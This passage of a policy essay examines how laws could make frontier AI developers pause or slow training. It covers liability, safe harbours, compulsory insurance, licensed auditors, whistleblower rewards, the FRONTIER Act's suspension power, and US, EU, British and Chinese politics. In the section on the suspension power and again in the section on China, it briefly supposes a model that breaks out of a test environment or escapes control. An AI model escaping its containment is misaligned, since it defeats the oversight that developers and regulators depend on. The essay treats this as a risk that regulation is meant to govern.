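The $411 million may be too high, because some customers would buy later. It is much too low if the delay makes the lab lose its place among the leaders, and then hardly any fine would be large enough. Lawmakers can also raise the chance of detection. Tripling that chance raises the expected penalty as much as tripling the fine, and a court is less likely to find the smaller fine excessive.

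### Liability for harm

People harmed by an AI system can already sue its developer. Under negligence, the usual American rule, the developer pays if it failed to take reasonable care. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains that courts consider how foreseeable and serious the harm was and how burdensome the safeguards would have been. Under strict liability, which applies to some especially dangerous activities, a developer would pay even if it had taken reasonable care.

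A company's safety framework can affect a negligence case because American courts usually let juries see a company's internal rules as evidence, but they don't treat every breach as negligence. Breaking a safety statute counts for more, since courts often treat it as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, according to Lawfare. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a victim could argue that a developer that broke its framework also broke a safety statute, though this argument is untested.

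Following a weak framework might not protect a company either. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites a case in which tugboat operators had a duty to listen to weather warnings by radio, regardless of industry custom. The paper argues that AI developers likewise have a duty to act on their own safety logs and risk assessments. But courts mostly compare a company with the best practice in its industry, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout. A careless lab may therefore look reasonable if every lab has low standards.

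Liability also has an upper limit, because a company cannot pay more than it has. In 2025, Trout thought that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay $20 billion in damages, that smaller start-ups probably could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might have to raise the money from investors. Anthropic looks much more able to pay that since its stock market listing. But a pandemic could do trillions of dollars of damage, and a company that would go bankrupt at $1 trillion has no financial reason to care whether the damage is $1 trillion or $10 trillion.

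*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposes a way around this limit. When a smaller accident reveals a risk of an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages equal to the expected cost of that catastrophe. If an accident did $10 million of damage, and the same carelessness carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the court would add $100 million. The paper concedes that existing law on punitive damages is poorly suited to this. A court would also have little evidence for a probability like 1 in 10,000.

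### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal claims if the company meets stated conditions. The policy's value depends almost entirely on what those conditions are.

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in February 2026, would have protected developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or did more than $1 billion of damage. It required little in return. According to PPC Land, a developer would have qualified if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model. A developer that published a good plan and carelessly failed to follow it could therefore have kept its protection.

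OpenAI supported the bill, saying the approach reduced serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) also quotes two law professors who objected. Anat Lior said that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on whether a company meant to do harm. Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires yearly audits. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state.

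A better safe harbour would make protection from liability depend on how a developer behaves. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers opt in to certification by a licensed private body. A certified developer would not be liable when other people misused its model. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body could also withdraw the protection if the developer broke the certification standards. The main objection is that victims of misuse would bear the losses if the standards were too low.

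California considered a similar bargain and gradually abandoned it. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes the original idea behind Senate Bill 813, backed by the advocacy group Fathom, as certification in exchange for some protection from liability. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that later versions weakened this protection. At first, certification was a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Then it only created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. In the version that became law in September 2026, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The final version is fairer to victims, but it gives companies much less reason to volunteer.

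*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a narrower safe harbour, in which a company pays a reduced penalty, or none, if a systematic audit finds a violation and the company promptly reports and corrects it. Serious or bad-faith violations would not qualify. The safe harbour would give companies a reason to look for their own failures, and victims would keep their right to compensation.

### Compulsory insurance

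An insurer that must pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it. It can charge careless companies more, inspect them, or refuse to cover them until they adopt safeguards. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers to inspect power plants and bases its premiums partly on what they find.

AI companies have little insurance against catastrophe. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that did not fund his study, favours a legal requirement to buy cover, but he warns that a badly designed one would achieve almost nothing. If the law required only about $100 million of cover and allowed exclusions, insurers would exclude catastrophes. The largest companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries.

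Trout would require a few frontier developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes from an independent, financially strong insurer. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the amount insured. He expects the market to fail above $500 million. The government could then encourage the labs to set up a jointly owned insurer, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover if the labs did not.

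At a rate of 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. If the insurer halved the premium in return for a 30-day delay, the lab in the opening example would save $100 million but lose $411 million. A discount could therefore cover the cost of better security and testing, but not of much delay. An insurer could have more effect by refusing cover. If the law also forbade uninsured companies to train frontier models, a lab that no insurer would cover would have to stop training.

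Insurers may not know what to charge. Trout finds that they price a danger fairly well once they have recognised it, even if they are unsure how likely it is. They price badly the dangers they never considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which affordable terrorism cover became scarce. Critics point out that insurers have struggled to tell safe companies from unsafe ones even in cybersecurity. Trout replies that insurers could still charge by a company's size and the uses of its products. Charging this way might discourage a lab from growing too fast, but it would not reward it for being more careful.

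Private insurers cannot cover the largest disasters. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the limit of private coverage in the low tens of billions of dollars. It adds that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse, which includes much of the danger from biological weapons.

Negligence law could also discourage insurers from supporting higher standards. A single insurer covering every lab would want them all to meet the industry standard, because a lab that fell short would be more likely to lose in court. But the insurer would have little interest in research that raised the standard, since that would make its other customers look careless. For this reason, Trout thinks strict liability would work better with insurance.

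### Private auditors that compete for clients

A government could set the goal and license private companies to check whether labs meet it, an approach called a "regulatory market." *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who argued that competition between these companies would encourage innovation. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that private verifiers are preferable to government testers because adequate safety tests do not exist yet and someone must develop them quickly.

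The most detailed version is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill would cover companies that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion developing AI. Each would have to hire a licensed auditor with access to its staff, systems and unredacted records.

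The auditor would report to the company and the Commerce Department at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to submit a plan to correct any problems, and the auditor would have another seven to judge whether the plan was enough. A company that refused access or did not respond could face a fine of up to $1 million a day.

Auditors who compete for clients may also compete to be lenient. To help prevent this, the FRONTIER Act would require auditors to be independent of the AI industry and let the government order extra assessments. An auditor would lose its licence if models it had verified proved too dangerous, unless it had reported the fault and the company had ignored its advice. However, the auditor would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct. Few firms might take the work without this immunity, since one disaster could bankrupt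 them, but it also means that a careless auditor risks only its licence.

The bill's standard is also loose. A model would pass if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A lab that believed its model would cure many diseases could use that belief to justify a very high risk, and an auditor would have no agreed way to check the lab's weighing of benefits against risk.

California's SB 813 sets up a much weaker version. Companies do not have to hire an auditor, and the state has until January 2028 to write the criteria for recognising auditors. Companies may pay the auditors who assess them, but the amount cannot depend on the result. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* requires a study of a similar scheme by November 2026.

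### Contracts, computing power and permits

A government can refuse to buy from a company that does not meet its safety conditions. If the lab in the example earned 1% of its revenue from government contracts, it would risk losing $500 million a year, slightly more than the delay would cost. This worked on the university biologists of 1976, who depended on federal research money. It is less likely to work on a lab that sells mainly to businesses. Officials who want the best model for their own work will also be tempted to waive the conditions, and they could use this bargaining power to demand fewer safeguards. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set rules for what they buy.

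An offer of public computing power would appeal mostly to universities and start-ups, because the leading labs obtain their own chips. Those labs do need building permits and electricity connections for new data centres, and a government could make a safety audit a condition of approval. But the condition would not affect data centres already in use, and a company could avoid it by building somewhere with weaker requirements.

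The FRONTIER Act would bar large developers from developing or operating a frontier model without registering. Like New York's rule, registration would involve no judgement of safety. Even if it worked as a permit, the penalty for ignoring it would be $10,000 a day, which would do little to deter a company losing $13.7 million a day.

### Executives, boards and whistleblowers

Shareholders pay for a company's fines, while the executive who decided to break the rule may keep a bonus. Personal penalties punish the executive directly. American financial law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. An AI law could similarly require the chief executive to certify that the company had followed its safety framework, and the board to confirm that it had seen the evidence.

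The usual objection to personal penalties is that they encourage executives to avoid learning bad news. If the law punishes only those who knew, a chief executive is safer when the test results stay with junior staff. Requiring executives to read and sign the results would make it harder for them to claim ignorance. Talented people might also refuse the job of safety officer if it carried a risk of prison but no authority to stop a model.

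Whistleblowers make penalties for violations more likely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that researchers generally consider whistleblower protections highly effective and cheap. California's SB 53 and European law protect some employees from retaliation, but New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provision, and none of these laws pays people for reporting. In large cases, the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial misconduct 10–30% of the money it collects.

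On the same terms, a 10% reward would be $150 million for a $1.5 billion fine but only $100,000 for a $1 million fine, which is not much for an engineer risking a career and valuable shares. If rewards raised the chance that a company pays the $1.5 billion fine from 10% to 30%, the expected penalty would rise from $150 million to $450 million, enough to make the 30-day delay the cheaper choice. Rewards could also lead some employees to make false reports, or to wait for a violation to grow before reporting it.

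### When penalties backfire

If a law punishes only broken promises, a larger fine can make companies promise less. Suppose a lab thinks that a promise to stop carries a 10% chance of leading to a $1.5 billion fine. The promise then has an expected cost of $150 million, which the lab can avoid by leaving it out. A $1 million fine would hardly affect what the lab wrote. Raising the fines in SB 53 without setting minimum standards could therefore lead companies to write frameworks that promise less.

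ARI, an American advocacy group, adds that SB 53 has no systematic way to check whether companies do what they say, so the state must rely on the press, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. The FRONTIER Act would deal with both problems by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks and by requiring yearly compliance audits.

Penalties can also discourage testing. *Operational Agency* explains that a company's internal safety reports can help a victim prove the company knew about a danger. The California Attorney General relies partly on this kind of knowledge in the case against OpenAI. A lab that never ran the test would have no incriminating result and would avoid the $411 million delay that a bad result might trigger.

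*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article by Ramakrishnan, concludes that no change in liability law can fully cure this tendency to avoid investigating and disclosing risks, according to a summary in the ALI Adviser. The article still favours developing negligence law. One proposal would let a victim take a case to a jury without further proof of carelessness if an AI system did something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it, such as theft. A lab could not escape such a claim by failing to test.

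Mandatory testing would also help, provided that the penalty for skipping a test were at least as large as the penalty for ignoring its result. So would lower penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. If the law punished companies as heavily for finding a danger as for hiding it, they would have a reason to avoid looking for dangers.

### Which tools could stop a training run

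| Tool | What a company must do to benefit | Could it support a halt? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Take reasonable care | Only indirectly, through fear of later damages |
| Shield like Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a plan | No |
| Safe harbour for certified companies | Keep meeting the standard | Only if the standard includes stopping |
| Compulsory insurance | Meet the insurer's conditions | Yes, if uninsured training is illegal |
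| Government contracts | Meet the contract's terms | Only for a company that needs the sales |
| Licensed auditors | Pass regular assessments | Only if a bad finding leads to an order |
| Personal penalties | Obey the law or an order | Yes, if the law or order requires a stop |
| Whistleblower rewards | Avoid violations that staff could report | Yes, by exposing secret training |

Lawmakers have shown little interest in forcing a shutdown. CSIS examined newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York up to June 2026 and found that none kept the shutdown requirement from California's vetoed SB 1047.

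The FRONTIER Act, introduced a month later, would instead let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". An auditor who found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order could last up to about 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a lab could not avoid the order by slightly changing the model.

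A company that defied the order would face a fine of up to $10 million a day. That is less than the $13.7 million a day the lab in the example would lose by stopping, so the other penalties would have to provide most of the reason to comply. Anyone who wilfully broke the order, or directed others to, could go to prison for up to ten years, and a court would have to order the company to comply.

The power depends on how officials interpret "imminent". A model that has broken out of a test environment but hurt nobody might not qualify, and the Secretary could decline to act even if it did. The bill would also stop other federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model on these grounds in any other way. That would protect companies from improvised or politically motivated orders, but it would leave the decision to one political appointee.

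A smaller expected penalty would be enough to make labs comply with a halt if the halt cost them less. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a temporary pause could require labs to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, so that they could keep earning money from their existing models. If that cut the loss in the example from a tenth of revenue to a fiftieth, the 30-day delay would cost $82 million. The expected fine, at $10 million a day, would exceed that cost if the lab had more than a 27% chance of having to pay.

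## What stands between the pledges and binding law?

In the United States, the main obstacle to a legal duty to stop or slow down is President Trump, who wants AI companies to regulate themselves and can veto what Congress passes. California has the best chance of creating such a duty in 2027, but Congress could override the state's law. The European Union is enforcing the rules it has, Britain has put off its AI bill, and China has no general AI law.

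### The White House

The Trump administration has opposed AI regulation since 2025, but it wavered after Anthropic disclosed the hacking ability of its Mythos model in April 2026. CSIS reports that the White House briefly considered requiring companies to submit their strongest models for review before release. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, talked about releasing models only "after they've been proven safe".

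The order Trump signed on 2 June only asks companies for early access. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, which Politico called a victory for the industry. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), companies saw partnership with the government as a way to avoid harsher measures.

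Ten days after the order, the government issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, a related model. The administration is therefore willing and able to restrict a model without a new law when it sees a threat to national security. But the directive did not limit how Anthropic trained the models.

The details of the voluntary reviews may matter more than the order suggests. Fortune (2026) describes reports that a company would keep a model in a high-security environment during the 30 days and limit its own employees' access. That would briefly restrict internal use, which most American rules do not regulate. The White House had not published the framework by October, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrats were demanding answers about it.

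Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House Accord confirmed the preference for self-regulation. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) add in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump planned to appoint someone to oversee the accord, along with a committee of about ten people.

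### The fight over state laws

Under a rule called preemption, federal law overrides conflicting state laws. A president alone cannot override state laws, and an agency can do so only with powers Congress has given it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025.

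The administration has tried to discourage state laws in other ways. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge them in court, and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises the plan as promoting innovation without new regulatory bodies.

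Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later sponsored the FRONTIER Act, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading labs twice a year.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The sponsors then took the FRONTIER Act from the draft and introduced it separately in July. Neither has become law, so the state laws still apply.

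### Congress after the elections

The outgoing Congress did not act on AI companies' September 2026 calls for a slowdown. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). Two weeks later, Johnson offered "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). Members of both parties on the Senate Commerce Committee were negotiating a bill, but *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found little agreement beyond the committee.

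The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. From January they will decide which bills get a vote, and their committees will be able to summon executives and demand documents, including the secret testing framework. Bills that haven't become law expire when the current Congress ends, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Democrats still cannot make law alone. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate, and then Trump's signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A bargain looks more likely than an override, because the White House and much of the industry want federal law to preempt state AI laws, and many Democrats want enforceable rules.

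In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the elections could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe, but will not end the patchwork of state laws. AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, so the new majority may put limited political effort into it.

### Which states are moving next

California's legislature will consider the most demanding bills, including SB 27's limits on research computing and AB 1's state-assigned evaluators. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, leaves office in January, so a successor will decide whether to sign them. SB 27's limits are due to start in April 2027, but a California law passed that year would normally take effect in January 2028. To meet the April date, legislators would have to pass the bill quickly as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in both houses.

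Michigan and Massachusetts have milder bills. CSIS reports that Michigan's bill would require outside audits, as Illinois now does, while the Massachusetts bill would only make developers disclose whether they use outside assessors. Michigan's bill was not close to passing in June 2026, and lawmakers could easily drop its audit requirement. New York removed a similar requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. California added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

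States have mostly enacted bills that require roughly what companies already do, and dropped the stricter ones. SB 27 would have to break that pattern to become law.

### Europe

The EU has not delayed its rules for frontier models or added a duty to stop training. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, by up to 16 months. The proposal did not affect the Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and that power took effect on schedule in August 2026. Tougher enforcement now depends more on the AI Office's staff and willingness to use its powers than on new legislation.

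### Britain

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The government still has no timetable for a bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee on human rights called for comprehensive AI legislation in September. In November, the government replied by stressing the role of existing regulators.

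Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles first. Britain will chair the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and Burnham hopes its members will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit that November. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he proposes four guardrails:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in
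- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- developers build AI for beneficial uses and keep it away from bad actors

None of these requires a company to stop or slow down, though the first could support such a rule if governments defined when people must step in. G20 agreements are also not legally binding, and they need the consent of both the United States and China.

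Dario Amodei has ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to Huamani and Chan. He thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to reach, joint testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Of these, the Compact's independent checks most resemble joint testing. Burnham is worried about self-improving AI, but the published guardrails do not include a speed limit.

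Waiting for other countries would delay steps Britain could take now, such as requiring incident reports or outside checks. A British law would have limited power over training in California, but it could set conditions for selling models in Britain. Burnham has acknowledged that governments may need to start introducing safeguards before the summit.

### China

China has no general AI law, but since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The rules focus heavily on political content, so they are a poor guide to how the government would treat a model that could escape control.

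The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in its plan for 2025. The subject remains on the government's agenda.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to test their models for weaknesses, protect data, be more open and research frontier risks. The commitments resemble the American ones of July 2023 and do not include the broader promise to stop training, which Zhipu had accepted at Seoul.

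### Do the large labs want to shut out rivals?

The best-known objection to the companies' calls for regulation comes from David Sacks, the former Trump official, who suspected the calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself, which in this case would make it harder for smaller companies to compete.

The concern is reasonable because many compliance costs are fixed. If testing and paperwork cost $10 million a year, they would take 2% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 0.02% at one that earns $50 billion. Informal rules can also favour large companies. Some developers that publish their models' weights told Fortune they did not know whether they could submit models for federal review. They feared customers would switch to closed models that seemed to have the government's approval.

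Revenue thresholds address much of this objection, because a start-up would face the main duties in SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act only after becoming large. Thresholds help less with open weights, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Any rule that requires developers to be able to withdraw a model will therefore be harder for open-weight developers to meet, whatever its supporters intend.

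A company's motive for proposing a law is also a poor guide to whether the law is good. Anthropic could benefit from outside testing that the public needs too. Legislators can instead check who would pay, who would be exempt and whether the law would bind the company that proposed it.

### Would a law come too early?

Opponents also argue that a legislature might set the wrong standard, as Anthropic did when it committed to security requirements it could not meet alone. Newsom raised a similar concern when he vetoed SB 1047, and the administration warns against "red tape and onerous regulation" in its AI plan.

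Although SB 53 was flexible, its definition of a reportable incident left out the Hugging Face break-in. That supports the critics' point about drafting but not the case for waiting, because California found the gap by having a law to test, and legislators can now correct it. CSIS similarly argues that state experiments should inform a federal law instead of being treated as an obstacle.

The case for waiting is stronger for a fixed limit on computing power than for incident reports or outside inspection. Inspectors will be useful under almost any later rule, but a fixed limit could become useless as algorithms improve. A legislature could reduce that risk by giving the limit an expiry date or letting an agency adjust it.

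Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, told Huamani and Chan that the industry could judge success as airlines do, by reliability and the absence of crashes. By that standard, the break-ins of 2026 suggest that regulation is late.

### What the companies have supported and opposed

Companies that endorse regulation in general have often opposed particular bills.

| Measure | Supporters | Opponents | Result |
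|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Elon Musk; Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Vetoed |
| Ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Anthropic | Dropped |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI, which asked the state to strengthen the law in 2026 | Law |
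| European Code of Practice, 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed; xAI signed one chapter | Meta refused to sign | In use |
| Illinois SB 3444, 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Not enacted |

OpenAI's record best supports the charge of inconsistency. The company has since become more open to regulation, and Gold and Wu describe it as the company most supportive of the Senate committee's talks. Anthropic has been more consistent, but it did not fully endorse SB 1047, the strictest bill in the table.

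Executives and investors also spend money separately from their companies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. The group campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safeguards.

The companies can reply that they want one national standard instead of fifty state ones. That position is respectable, since conflicting rules are expensive to follow. It is more convincing from a company that supports a specific federal bill with penalties than from one that asks Congress to remove state laws first and decide on a replacement later.

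### Could a weak federal law be worse than none?

A federal law could leave the public less protected if it replaced strong state rules with weak national ones. If the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act began in mid-2027, for example, states could not enforce a law like SB 27 until mid-2030, a long time at AI's present rate of progress.

But the same draft would have required audits of the leading labs, which neither California nor New York requires. A national audit requirement might be worth more than several state disclosure laws, especially if states never pass anything stronger. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026), Obernolte presents the draft as a clear federal framework that would protect Americans and keep the country in the lead.

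Congress could avoid most of the trade-off by setting a national minimum that states may exceed, as Amodei proposed in November. If it insists on preemption, it could limit the damage by overriding a state rule only once an equivalent federal rule is in force.

### What the public wants

In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans preferred the rules.

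In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, published in April 2025, 58% of the Americans polled worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far.

Neither survey asked about a legal duty to stop training, and both were done before the break-ins of 2026. Respondents can support "rules" without giving anything up, and the word can cover anything from privacy notices to a ban. The polls show that a politician could vote for regulation without offending most voters, but they don't show that voters would punish a politician who didn't.

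### What could change the outlook

Several events in the next year will show whether governments are prepared to go further:

- **Before the G20 meeting in Miami:** Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards.
- **January 2027:** New York's law takes effect, the new Congress meets and California's legislature returns.
- **End of January:** The White House Accord's signatories are due to adopt minimum safety controls.
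- **November 2027:** G20 leaders consider the Manchester Compact.

If the companies miss the Accord's January deadline, Democrats will have a stronger case for turning its measures into law. If they meet it, Congress will have standards to copy, although these may be weak. A court ruling in California's case against OpenAI could also lead the companies to prefer a clear federal rule to years of lawsuits.

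Another serious incident would probably have more effect than any of these dates, as accidents did in the chemical and nuclear industries. A law written in a hurry could be bad, which is a reason to prepare bills in advance.

The slower plans may not keep up with the technology. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will match the best human AI researchers at the end of 2027. That would be within weeks of the G20 summit that is due to agree on the first set of principles.
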